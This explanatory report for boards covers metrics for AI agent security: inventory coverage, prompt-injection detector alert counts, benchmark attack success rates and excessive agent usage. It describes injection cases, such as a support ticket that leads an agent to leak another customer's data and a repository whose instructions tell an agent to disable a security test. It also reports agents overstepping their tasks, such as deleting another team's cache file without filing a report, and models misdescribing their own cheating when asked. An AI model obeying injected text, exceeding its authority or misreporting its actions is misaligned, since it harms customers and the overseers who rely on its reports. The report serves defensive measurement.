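Errors can also make the estimate too high. If the same agent is "AP-bot-2" in one log and "invoice-svc" in the other, analysts may count it twice. Missing 20 of the 120 matches would raise the estimate from 600 to 720. Searches that cover different systems, such as one of cloud systems and one of laptops, will overlap very little and can produce a total that is far too high. Agents that appear or disappear between the two searches also reduce the overlap, so the company should run both over the same period.

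The company can check the estimate by searching a small part of the organization thoroughly by some other means. If the estimate of 600 is right, the 420 known agents are 70% of the total, so about 70% of the agents in a representative sample should already be on the list. Suppose the security team picks 50 employees at random, interviews each of them, and finds 40 agents. The estimate looks reasonable if 28 of those agents were already on the list, but it is far too low if only 12 were. The company would probably also learn more about why people avoid the official route from the interviews than from another log search.

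Directors should see both percentages, because they can move in opposite directions. If the company finds 100 of its missing agents next month and maps 40 of them, coverage of known agents drops from 95% to 84% (439 out of 520), while coverage of estimated agents rises from 66.5% to 73% (439 out of 600). The company is, if anything, safer, but a manager whose bonus depended on the first percentage would be penalized for finding those agents.

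### What CISOs report about their own coverage

Most of the available evidence measures how confident companies are in their inventories, not how complete the inventories are. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers 306 CISOs and other senior security executives in six countries, a third of them in the UK and a quarter in Japan. Okta finalised the data in June 2026 with the research firm Apprize360 Intelligence. Okta sells tools for managing agent identities and recommends them in the report.

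Only 47% of respondents were confident that they could identify all the AI agents in their environment, and fewer than 30% agreed strongly. Lack of visibility into AI identities was the most common barrier to security, named by 48%. Some 68% of respondents saw at least some unsanctioned use of AI.

The 47% is a share of executives, not a coverage rate, so it doesn't measure what share of agents any of them had found. A CISO who admits to not knowing about every agent might have found 98% of them, while a confident one might be missing 180. German CISOs reported the highest confidence in their oversight of agents, yet 58% placed their own company in one of the two lowest of four maturity levels. They made up 8.5% of the sample, or about 26 people, so the result shows that confidence and maturity can diverge but is weak evidence about Germany as a whole.

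Executives may also overrate their controls. Okta's top maturity level describes companies with "automated, real-time access controls", but only half of the companies at that level could revoke an agent's access within minutes. The other half either defined "real time" loosely or overrated their controls.

Okta also found that 21% of the companies it surveyed said they manage agents' access with shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, while 20% leave access to whichever team deployed the agent. The first group would have trouble meeting the tests for a separate identity or limited credentials, and the second may well have trouble naming accountable owners. Neither figure shows what share of agents is covered, because a company with one shared account and a company with 300 could give the same answer.

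Among CISOs who were fully confident that they knew where their agents were, roughly 80% were still highly concerned about excessive access and permissions. Among all respondents, 81% were concerned about excessive access, so knowing where the agents are seems to make hardly any difference to this worry. If "fully confident" means those who agreed strongly, the group contains fewer than 92 people. A vendor of access controls also has an interest in reporting that the worry persists. But the CISOs' concern is reasonable, because finding an agent doesn't change its permissions.

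### What a mapped agent can still do

Borah gives the example of a customer support agent that reads a ticket containing a hidden instruction to look up a different customer's account and include the details in the reply. The agent complies. It has logged in correctly and has permission to read the data, because someone set it up for a two-week pilot with a token from an existing role. That token covers the entire customer table, and nobody narrowed its access after the pilot.

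Giving this agent its own identity and a conscientious owner would raise the company's coverage and help investigators find out, after the disclosure, which agent did it and whom to call. It wouldn't have prevented the disclosure, whereas a token limited to the customer who wrote the ticket would have. The tests for limited credentials are therefore a better guide to potential harm than the tests for a register entry or an owner.

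Weighting coverage by blast radius makes the percentage more useful. OpenAI suggests starting with the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For an agent that pays invoices, this might be its daily payment cap.

Suppose that 40 of the company's 420 known agents can each lose up to $50,000 a day, and the other 380 up to $1,000 each. The total is $2.38 million a day. The company has 21 unmapped agents, and everything depends on which ones they are:

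| Unmapped agents | Ordinary coverage | Potential daily loss from unmapped agents | Coverage weighted by potential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 low-impact | 95% | $21,000 | 99% |
| 6 low-impact, 15 high-impact | 95% | $756,000 | 68% |

In the second case, the company should start with the 15 high-impact agents, but the ordinary percentage gives it no reason to, and the other six are probably easier to map.

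The weights are guesses, and some are much less reliable than others. A payment cap can be checked, but the cost of disclosing 10,000 customer records depends on the records and on who gets them. The company is also least likely to have examined the permissions of the unmapped agents, and the 180 unfound agents have no weights at all. A simple count for each risk tier would be enough for most boards. "25 of the 40 agents that can move large sums are mapped" is easier to understand than "weighted coverage is 68%", and harder to manipulate because there are no weights to adjust.

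Even weighted coverage doesn't measure the total potential loss. If the company mapped every known agent and then raised each payment cap fivefold, weighted coverage would stay at 100% while the potential loss from high-impact agents rose from $2 million to $10 million a day. The report therefore also needs the dollar figure, or at least the number of agents in the top tier.

Borah would go further and replace coverage with the time between an attacker compromising a credential and that credential becoming useless. Borah argues that this time can't be short unless the company knows its agents, their owners and their permissions, whereas coverage can be 100% while revocation takes weeks. It's a good measure, and a company can test part of it with a drill in which it picks an agent, announces that its key has leaked, and times how long the key keeps working. But Borah is too optimistic that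 one number can replace all the others. A drill can only include agents the company knows about, so the fictional company could revoke access for any of its 420 known agents in 30 seconds and still have no way to stop the other 180.

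## What does a count of prompt injection alerts tell a board?

An injection detector covers only the agents connected to it, so the 180 agents that the fictional company has not found add nothing to its alert count. For connected agents, the count depends mostly on how much they read and how sensitive the detector is. A company could get 10,000 alerts in a month when attackers sent it only 100 malicious items, and the detector might still miss the one item that caused a loss.

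### How detectors work

Some detectors check the content that reaches an agent, and others check the actions it proposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes both. "Probes" inspect what a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, a second detector checks each proposed action and blocks those that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

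Content detectors are typically classifiers, programs trained on examples to sort text into categories. A classifier scores each item on how closely it resembles an injection and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Text tends to score highly if it contains instructions to an AI system or requests to send data somewhere unrelated to the task. The vendor often sets the threshold, and lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

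Plenty of harmless text looks suspicious. A supplier that really has changed banks will ask for payment to a new account, and a security newsletter may quote an attack to warn people about it. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes another example from Datadog, a monitoring software company, where some agents score stored conversations between other agents and their users. Such a conversation might contain an instruction to ignore the scoring rules. That could distort the score, but the scoring agent can't call tools or act for a user, so Datadog evaluates these agents separately to avoid needless alerts.

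A check on actions has more information to use, because it can compare the action with the task. A payment to an account missing from the supplier records looks wrong whatever the email said. Some of these checks are models that make a judgement, and others are fixed rules, such as a payment cap. OpenAI calls the model-based checks advisory and warns companies never to rely on them alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically. If a detector only raises alerts, a person or another control has to stop the action.

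The company also has to decide what counts as one alert. A single malicious invoice could set off the content detector when it arrives and the action detector when the agent tries to pay. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Because the emails are identical, a detector will probably flag nearly all of them or nearly none, so one attack could add anywhere from zero to a thousand alerts to the month's count.

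### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the company's agents read 1,000,000 items in a month, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 90% of the malicious items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Both figures sound respectable, and they produce:

- 90 true alerts (90% of 100)
- 9,999 false alerts (1% of 999,900)
- 10 missed attacks

Of the 10,089 alerts, 0.9% are real. Even a detector that isn't especially bad can produce this result, because harmless items outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one. At that ratio, a small error rate on harmless items produces far more false alerts than true ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it also affects medical screening for rare diseases.

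Now suppose the vendor improves the detector so that it wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless items. False alerts fall to about 1,000 and the total to 1,090, a drop of 89%. On a chart of alerts, this would look like a major security improvement, even though attackers have sent as many malicious items as before and the detector still misses 10 of them.

The improvement is real, since analysts have far fewer alerts to read, but the chart could look almost the same if detection had become worse. Reducing false alerts usually means missing more attacks. If the vendor had just raised the alert threshold, the detector might have caught 70% of attacks instead of 90%. The total would then be 1,070 alerts, almost the same as 1,090, but missed attacks would have tripled from 10 to 30.

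Several other changes can move the count:

| What changes | Alerts in the month | Change in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,089 | – |
| Attackers send twice as many malicious items | 10,178 | +1% |
| Agents read 20% more harmless items | 12,089 | +20% |
| The company connects more agents, which read 500,000 items, 50 of them malicious | about 15,130 | +50% |
| A more sensitive detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the rest | 20,093 | +99% |

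A doubling of attacks is the change a board would most want to know about, but it has the smallest effect, adding 89 alerts. Chance alone would typically move the monthly total by about 100, assuming the detector's errors are independent.

Connecting more agents is a good decision even though it makes the number look worse, because attackers were already sending those 50 malicious items and the company couldn't see them. The more sensitive detector is harder to judge because it catches five more attacks a month but gives analysts about 10,000 more false alerts.

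When attacks are this rare, the number of alerts divided by the number of items read is roughly the detector's false-alarm rate. Here it is 10,089 out of 1,000,000, or 1.01%, and the actual false-alarm rate is 1%. A director who follows this percentage each month is therefore mainly tracking how often the detector raises false alarms.

Vendors' figures may not help much in estimating false alarms. Anthropic's injection tables show how much its probes reduce successful attacks, but not how often the probes flag harmless content. Anthropic says its separate classifiers for cybersecurity misuse produce fewer false positives in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5, but still block some legitimate uses. If a vendor adjusted an injection detector in the same way, its customers' alert counts would fall even if the customers changed nothing. A company can measure its own false-alarm rate by running the detector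 over old emails and documents that it knows to be harmless.

### What false alarms do to analysts

At three minutes per alert, 10,089 alerts would take about 504 hours to review, which is full-time work for more than three analysts. They would read about 111 false alerts for each real one, so an analyst who closed every alert as false unread would be right more than 99% of the time.

This leads to alert fatigue, where people stop examining alerts carefully because the last few hundred were false alarms. NIST warns of a similar habit in people who click "allow" without reading. The 90% detection rate then becomes misleading, because an alert that nobody reads doesn't stop an attack unless the detector also blocks the content. If tired analysts overlook a third of the 90 real alerts, only 60 of the 100 attacks get a proper response.

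Reviewing a sample saves time but gives a poor estimate of how many alerts are real. A random 500 of the 10,089 alerts would contain four or five real ones on average, and could easily contain two or eight.

Combining signals works better. Levine and colleagues built a detection that triggers only when the same session contains both a prompt that looks like an attempt to extract data and a tool result with credentials or certain kinds of personal information. They left out ordinary email addresses, which turn up in routine work.

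A rough calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the company lets agents continue after a content alert, and a second check flags 80% of the sessions with real attacks but only 1% of those with false alerts. Requiring both signals leaves 72 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so 42% are real instead of 0.9%. However, the priority queue then omits 18 real attacks that the first detector caught, as well as the 10 it missed. The calculation assumes that harmless text that triggers the first check is no more likely than other harmless text to trigger the second, which may be optimistic.

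The combined alert still needs investigation. Datadog found that a flagged prompt followed by sensitive output didn't prove that data had left the company. To prove that, someone would need to find the data in a reply to the outsider or in a network request to an unauthorised destination.

### From malicious text to completed effect

OpenAI wants investigators to be able to distinguish an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from an unauthorised action that took effect. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. A detector may or may not flag these instructions. If the agent follows them, the repository's rules should block the unsafe changes, and the agent has permission to propose a fix but not to merge it into the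 main code. The agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing reaches production.

This episode would add one alert or none to the count, and would have added the same number if the repository had lacked such rules and the change had gone live.

Counting each stage separately gives a much clearer picture. In a full year, the fictional company has 12 million items, of which 1,200 are malicious. This example assumes that the detector withholds whatever it flags, so the agents see only the items it missed. The later figures are illustrative.

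| Stage | Number in the year | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious items arrive | 1,200 | 1 in 10,000 items |
| The detector flags them | 1,080 | 90% of malicious items |
| Unflagged items influence an agent | 6 | 5% of the 120 missed items |
| A control blocks the agent's action | 5 | 83% of attempted actions |
| The agent completes an unauthorised effect | 1 | 0.08% of malicious items |

Over the same year the detector raises about 121,000 alerts, but the one completed effect came from an item it missed. When a detector successfully withholds everything it flags, all the damage comes from content that never raised an alert. A board that followed the alert count would therefore be looking at attacks that had already failed.

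If the company withheld flagged items, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean also holding back about 10,000 harmless items a month, including some genuine invoices. Many companies will prefer to let the agent continue and record an alert. Flagged items can then cause damage too, so how quickly analysts respond matters much more.

The rates are useful because each one suggests a different fix. If the detection rate falls, the security team needs to look at the detector. If missed items influence agents more often, the company may need a more robust model or may need to stop some agents from reading outside content. If fewer actions are blocked, the problem is in the payment system or the repository rules. A rise in the number of blocked actions is ambiguous, because it shows that the last control is working but also that more attacks are reaching it.

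The company can't count the malicious items that its detector missed, so it has to estimate them. One method is to plant harmless test injections in the material its agents normally read and measure the share that the detector flags. If the detector flags 90% of them, and analysts confirm 1,080 real attacks among its alerts, the estimated total is 1,080 ÷ 0.9, or 1,200. The estimate will be too low if real injections are harder to detect than the test ones.

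An injection's influence on an agent is hard to see unless the agent attempts an action. The agent might write a misleading summary or, as at Datadog, give a wrong score without making any tool calls. The five or six attempted actions are therefore a minimum count of the cases of influence.

The stages don't always happen in order. Datadog's researchers reproduced an attack in which a malicious add-on for a coding agent ran commands that exposed a credential before the add-on's text reached the model. The model then refused to cooperate, so anyone who judged the attack by the model's response would have recorded it as a failure, even though the credential had already been exposed.

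To count the later stages, a company needs records that trace each action to its effect and show which approvals and blocks applied, as OpenAI recommends. Evidence of the effect is probably the easiest part to neglect, because it is often in the payment system or the customer database rather than the security team's logs. Without it, a company can report how many attempts were made but not how many succeeded.

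OpenAI would base an incident's severity on what changed, what remains active and whether other agents may be exposed. However, its definition of an incident includes failures that "could plausibly create" an unauthorised effect, so some blocked attempts would count, and two companies could disagree about which. Reporting completed effects on a separate line avoids this disagreement.

### How well models resist injection in tests

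Whether an agent follows malicious text that reaches it depends heavily on the model. Developers now publish test results for this. The most comparable come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It uses public competition attacks that worked well across different models, with goals that include stealing data, destroying it and making unintended payments.

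In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. In September, Anthropic reported a larger version, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in the given number of attempts.

| Model | Version of test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
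| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | – | – | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | – | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July | – | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | – | – | 43.9% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model in September from a developer other than Anthropic, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts. Anthropic has an interest in publishing a comparison in which its own models do best. But the testing conditions don't seem to favour it, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

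An attacker's chance of success evidently depends a great deal on the model. On the July figures, an attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol than with 15 against Opus 5. A company that switched its invoice agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5 could reduce its exposure considerably, but its alert count would stay the same because the detector would still scan the same emails.

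Opus 5's scores are also hard to compare over time. Its 15-attempt figure rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, but the September test had nine more scenarios and hundreds of new attacks. It also included answers from an older model that sometimes responds in place of Opus 5. A director who saw only the two percentages might conclude that the model had become less safe.

The substitution happens because Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards can pass a request to Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, not on any of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. So the model named in a company's agent register may not be the one that processes a suspicious file.

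Attackers' success also depends on where the agent works. In the September benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it was coding, and never when it used other tools. VentureBeat noted that rates for the earlier Opus 4.8 varied by an order of magnitude between settings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks that users typed directly rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. An invoice agent mostly faces the second kind.

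These figures go out of date quickly. In late September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warned that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), notes that its system card has a separate section on injection. A company should check the system card for the exact version it runs, and check again when it upgrades.

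### Why one attempt is the wrong test

Attackers can usually try again, and they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. Someone who wants to fool an AI agent that processes invoices, for example, can send a new invoice every day. The success rate for a single attempt therefore understates the risk.

If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on an Anthropic model from November 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

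The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If nine of ten agents never fall for an attack and the tenth falls half the time, the average success rate for one attempt is 5%. Repeated attempts raise the success rate only for the tenth agent, where ten attempts are almost certain to succeed at least once. The low average would hide a serious risk if that agent pays invoices, so the company should test its most dangerous agents individually.

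Fixed sets of known attacks have a further weakness. Anthropic warns that they can provide a false sense of security, because a model may resist the familiar attacks and still fail against new ones. It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. In the coding test, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. These are the results for Fable 5.1, including the requests that Opus 4.8 answered:

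| Attacker | Probes | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of Shade | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Earlier version of Shade | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger version of Shade | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger version of Shade | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes eliminated more than three-quarters of the successful attempts, which is a good result by that measure. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. If each scenario were a company's agent and one success were enough to empty an account, the probes would have protected only two of those 38 agents.

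Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the evaluation, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target works. Repeated attempts also make detection more likely. For both reasons, the real risk is probably well below these percentages. The test is still informative about persistent attackers, such as a former employee who knows the invoice system and has months to keep trying.

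Results look better in other settings. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in a web browser on 110 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. With both the probes and the check on actions, none did, though a test of that size can't rule out a low success rate. In July, the same safeguards had reduced the success rate of attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through the screen, however, two attempts out of 2,800 succeeded with the probes on, and two with them off.

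These results suggest that a company gains a lot from checking actions as well as content, but not that it can ignore how much damage a successful attack could do. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A payment cap, for example, limits the loss whichever model reads the invoice and however many times the attacker tries.

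### The case for keeping the count

In *12 KPIs to Prove Your AI Agent Security Program Works in 2026*, Rushali argues that the number of injection attempts detected over time indicates how much pressure attackers are applying. Rushali writes for Akto, the agent security vendor that also employs Borah. Rushali calls this number the "detection rate", although it is a count and doesn't show what share of attacks the detector catches, and concedes that a rise may only mean that detection has improved.

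At the fictional company, the count would be a poor measure of attack pressure, because doubling the attacks would raise it by only 1%. A more precise detector would make the count much more useful. If the detector wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless items, the company would get about 100 alerts a month, 90 of them real, and doubling the attacks would raise the total to about 190. Rushali's argument may therefore become stronger as detectors improve. Until then, the number of attacks analysts confirm is a better guide, as long as the company reviews alerts equally thoroughly each month.

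A count can also show that monitoring is switched on. If alerts drop from 10,000 to zero, the detector has almost certainly stopped working, and someone should find out why. But a partial failure is hard to spot from the count. Suppose the invoice agent, which moves money, reads 2% of the company's items, and an update disconnects it from the detector. The agent would go unmonitored, but alerts would fall by only about 2%, which nobody would notice. Sending every agent a harmless test injection each day would reveal the problem within 24 hours.

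The security team has the best reasons to keep the raw count. The count helps the team decide how many analysts to schedule, and a cluster of alerts from one sender may reveal the persistence that makes repeated attempts dangerous. Rushali puts the count on the security operations dashboard and gives boards the trend in incidents instead. The same article lists "alerts generated" among the numbers that measure effort rather than effect.

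Another of Rushali's 12 metrics, the share of policy violations that guardrails block, is closer to what a board needs, but it leaves out violations that nobody detects. In the fictional company's year, controls blocked five of six unauthorised actions, or 83%. If nobody had noticed the loss from the sixth, the company would have reported five out of five, or 100%.

Directors who receive the raw count should also see how many items the agents read, and the dates when anyone changed the detector or connected more agents. A rise from 10,089 alerts to 15,130 would worry most boards, but they would rightly be reassured if they learned that the company had just started monitoring another 500,000 items a month.

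## What counts as excessive usage, and how is its rate calculated?

Companies track excessive usage to catch agents that get stuck repeating a step or do more than anyone asked. Either failure can cause a loss even if the agent never reads a malicious email, and an injection detector will usually not flag it. People use "excessive usage" for three different things, so a report that puts it at 1% needs to include the definition used.

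Suppose the fictional company's agents complete 50,000 runs a month, where a run is everything an agent does between receiving a task and finishing it. The three rates might look like this:

| What the rate covers | Formula | The company's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption above a limit | runs above the limit ÷ all runs | 500 ÷ 50,000 = 1% |
| Actions outside the task's authority | consequential actions outside the task ÷ all consequential actions | 30 ÷ 30,000 = 0.1% |
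| Permissions held but never used | permissions unused for 90 days ÷ all permissions held | 6,300 ÷ 8,400 = 75% |

Consequential actions are those that move money, change a record, or open or send sensitive data. Averaging the three percentages would be meaningless because they have different denominators and call for different fixes. An unused permission isn't usage in the ordinary sense, but it affects what an agent could do if something went wrong.

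OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, treats excessive consumption and excessive agency as separate risks. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let people run a language model without effective limits, which can exhaust a budget or make a service unavailable. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions caused by tools that do too much, permissions that are too broad, or too much freedom to act without approval.

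Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account, reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth when OWASP (2026) updated its list in August. The ranking gives three-quarters of its weight to a vote of practitioners and the rest to a collection of 7,714 public incidents. The vote and the incidents agreed most clearly on the rise of excessive agency. The incidents alone would have put prompt injection outside the top ten, which the list's editors attribute to better defences. The ranking gives boards a reason to care about agents that overstep, but it can't show how often a particular company's agents do.

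### How an agent runs up a bill

Model developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a little shorter than an English word. (These tokens have nothing to do with the access tokens that agents use to log in.) A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software typically sends it the history of the run again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model will have read this many after *n* steps:

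total tokens = 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

That comes to 110,000 tokens after 10 steps and 10.1 million after 100, so ten times as many steps use about 92 times as many tokens. Many providers charge less for repeated text, and some agents' software shortens the history, so actual bills rise less steeply. An agent that keeps trying to open a missing file can still cost far more in its second hour than in its first.

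Retries can also multiply. For example, an agent might try a failed lookup three times, with the tool making three attempts each time and the network software making three attempts for each of those. One decision then produces 27 requests, even though no engineer set a limit above three.

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism by flooding a pay-per-use service with operations that the victim pays for, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". According to Invicti, the 2026 list puts more emphasis on how little this costs the attacker, and a limit on the number of requests is no longer considered sufficient. A limit of 100 requests an hour counts a one-cent request the same as a $40 one. The list therefore recommends spending caps, controls that count tokens, and circuit breakers that halt an agent.

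The unit a company uses to measure usage affects which excessive runs it catches. An agent that submits the same payment 50 times makes many calls but may use few tokens, while one that rereads a 300-page contract uses many tokens in a handful of calls. An agent waiting on a crashed system may run for hours and cost almost nothing. A company can set limits on tokens, calls, cost and run time together, as long as it counts a run that exceeds several limits only once.

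A director should also find out what happens when a run reaches its limit. tianpan.co's *Token Amplification* (2026), a post on a personal blog, recommends checking the budget before each tool call and before the agent starts any helper agents, and aborting the run if it exceeds the limit. If the software only logs a warning, the run keeps spending. A count of 500 flagged runs could therefore mean that the software stopped them all, perhaps losing some useful work, or that they all carried on.

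### What counts as normal

A company can set a limit with a fixed cap, the agent's own history, or a comparison with similar agents.

A fixed cap is easy to explain and enforce, but 200,000 tokens may be far too many for an agent that summarises meetings and too few for one that reconciles a year's accounts. Separate caps for different kinds of work help, though someone has to revise them when the work changes.

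Comparing an agent's usage with its own history accounts for these differences automatically. PromptShield's *Unbounded consumption (token flooding)*, a vendor's page, suggests comparing each day's cost with the median of the last 30 days. But a new agent has no history, and such comparisons can miss gradual growth. For example, if an alert goes off only when an agent's monthly token use more than doubles, an agent whose use grows by 50% a month will be using about 130 times as many tokens after a year without setting it off.

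Comparing similar agents works from the first week. If 12 subsidiaries each run an invoice agent and one uses four times as many tokens per invoice as the others, the security team can investigate it. But if a software update sends all 12 into loops, the comparison will miss the problem because their usage will still be similar. The method also fails for an agent that does a job no other agent does.

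Most companies will probably want a fixed cap to stop runs and one of the comparisons to decide which runs to investigate.

### 500 flagged runs and one missing database

Security teams often set limits with a percentile. A limit at the 99th percentile is the level of consumption that 99% of normal runs stay below. With 50,000 runs a month, it will flag about 500 of them even when nothing is wrong. PromptShield suggests the 95th percentile for the amount of text a model produces in a conversation, which would flag about 2,500.

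Suppose an agent asked to clear out old test data connects to the wrong server and deletes the customer database. The run takes four tool calls, 20 seconds and 9,000 tokens, which is well within the limit, so it is not among the 500. It makes the rate look very slightly better, because it adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

A stricter limit wouldn't help much. With a limit at the 50th percentile, the company would flag 25,000 runs a month and still miss this one if it used less computing than the median run. Deleting a database takes only a short command, and the amount of computing an agent uses has little to do with how much damage its commands can do.

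The consumption rate can still help find loops if the company calculates the limit from a period it has checked and then keeps it fixed. If the company recalculates the 99th percentile from each month's runs, the rate will be 1% every month, even if every agent doubles its consumption. With a fixed limit, the company should expect about 500 flagged runs a month, and chance alone would typically move that by about 22 if the runs were independent. A month with 650 would need an explanation, though the cause might be harmless, such as the end of the financial year or a decision to give agents longer tasks.

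The number of flagged runs also doesn't show how far they exceeded the limit. Five hundred runs that each cost a few cents too much add up to very little, whereas a single loop could cost $20,000 and add only one to the count. The monthly figures should therefore include the cost of the most expensive run and the share of total spending that came from flagged runs.

### Limits in money go stale

Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of getting a given level of performance from AI has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

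Suppose a normal invoice run costs 50 cents and the company caps each run at $5, or ten times the normal cost. If the company's costs fall at Epoch AI's rate, the cap will be 19 times the normal cost after three months. After a year, the same run will cost about 4 cents, and the cap will be about 130 times the normal cost. A looping agent could then take far more actions before reaching the cap, and if those actions are duplicate payments, the company has become less safe without anyone changing a setting.

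The $5 cap would still protect the computing budget as well as before, but it would no longer be a good way to detect unusual behaviour. For detection, the company should set the limit as a multiple of the normal cost and update it at least every quarter, or set it in tokens and tool calls instead. Token limits also need review, because a new model may use more or fewer tokens for the same job.

Epoch AI's estimate also won't match every company's bill, because it describes the price of a fixed level of performance. A company that always buys the newest model, or gives its agents harder work, may see its cost per run stay flat or rise. A cap on the payments an agent makes does not have this problem, since the prices suppliers charge are not falling by a factor of 13.

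### Leaderboards that reward high usage

In 2026 some companies ranked employees on leaderboards by how many tokens they used, which encouraged the behaviour that a consumption limit is supposed to catch. Managers wanted people to adopt AI, and tokens are simple to count. But an employee can climb such a ranking by leaving an agent running overnight, asking for ten versions of a report, or choosing the wordiest model available.

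A leaderboard can also distort the baseline. Suppose 99% of genuine runs use fewer than 400,000 tokens, so a loop that uses 800,000 is clearly unusual. Then employees start padding their work, and 5% of all runs exceed a million tokens. If the company sets its limit at the 99th percentile of those months, the limit will be above a million, and the loop will be classed as normal.

PwC warns against relying solely on sessions, users or tokens. A rising token count could appear as good news in an adoption report and as bad news in the CISO's report, when neither reader knows whether the work was worth doing. PwC recommends pairing usage data with measures of outcomes, such as progress towards strategic goals. For an invoice agent, the measure could be tokens per correctly paid invoice. If the agent's token use doubles while the number of correct payments stays the same, the company is getting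 half as many correct payments per token, regardless of any change in token prices.

A CISO who reports excessive consumption needs to know whether another department is awarding prizes for heavy use. The goal isn't necessarily low usage, though. An employee near the top of the ranking may be doing excellent work with agents, and a limit that penalizes all heavy users could push staff towards unapproved tools.

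### When an agent does more than anyone asked

People rarely list everything an agent mustn't do. The agent works out which steps would achieve the goal, and those steps could use any tool it can access. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription. The renewal would help the agent finish its work, so it can look like part of the job.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a similar case from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where software teams store components they reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The task required deleting files, so a rule that allowed or prohibited all deletion could not have protected that file without also blocking the task.

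To calculate the share of actions outside the task's authority, the company first has to record what each task allows. Software can then check clear limits, such as whether an agent on an invoice task may sign contracts. People have to judge cases like the build cache.

The rate depends heavily on the denominator. If the company's agents take 600,000 actions a month, mostly lookups, 30 unauthorised actions are 0.005% of the total but 0.1% of the 30,000 consequential actions. The second figure is more useful because extra lookups can't dilute it. The report should also separate attempted actions from completed ones. If the payment system and other controls blocked 28 of the 30, two unauthorised actions took effect.

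Few companies will review all 30,000 actions by hand. Suppose reviewers check a random 1,000 and find two outside the task's authority, a rate of 0.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, or from 7 to more than 200 actions across the month. A sample of this size can reveal a serious problem, but a drop from two cases to one the next month would be too small to show that the rate had fallen.

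Asking agents to report their own excessive usage doesn't work well, though it would be cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when researchers asked about it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even models that acknowledged an action often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. An agent that misunderstood its authority will leave out the actions reviewers want to find, so the company needs records from the systems the agent acted on.

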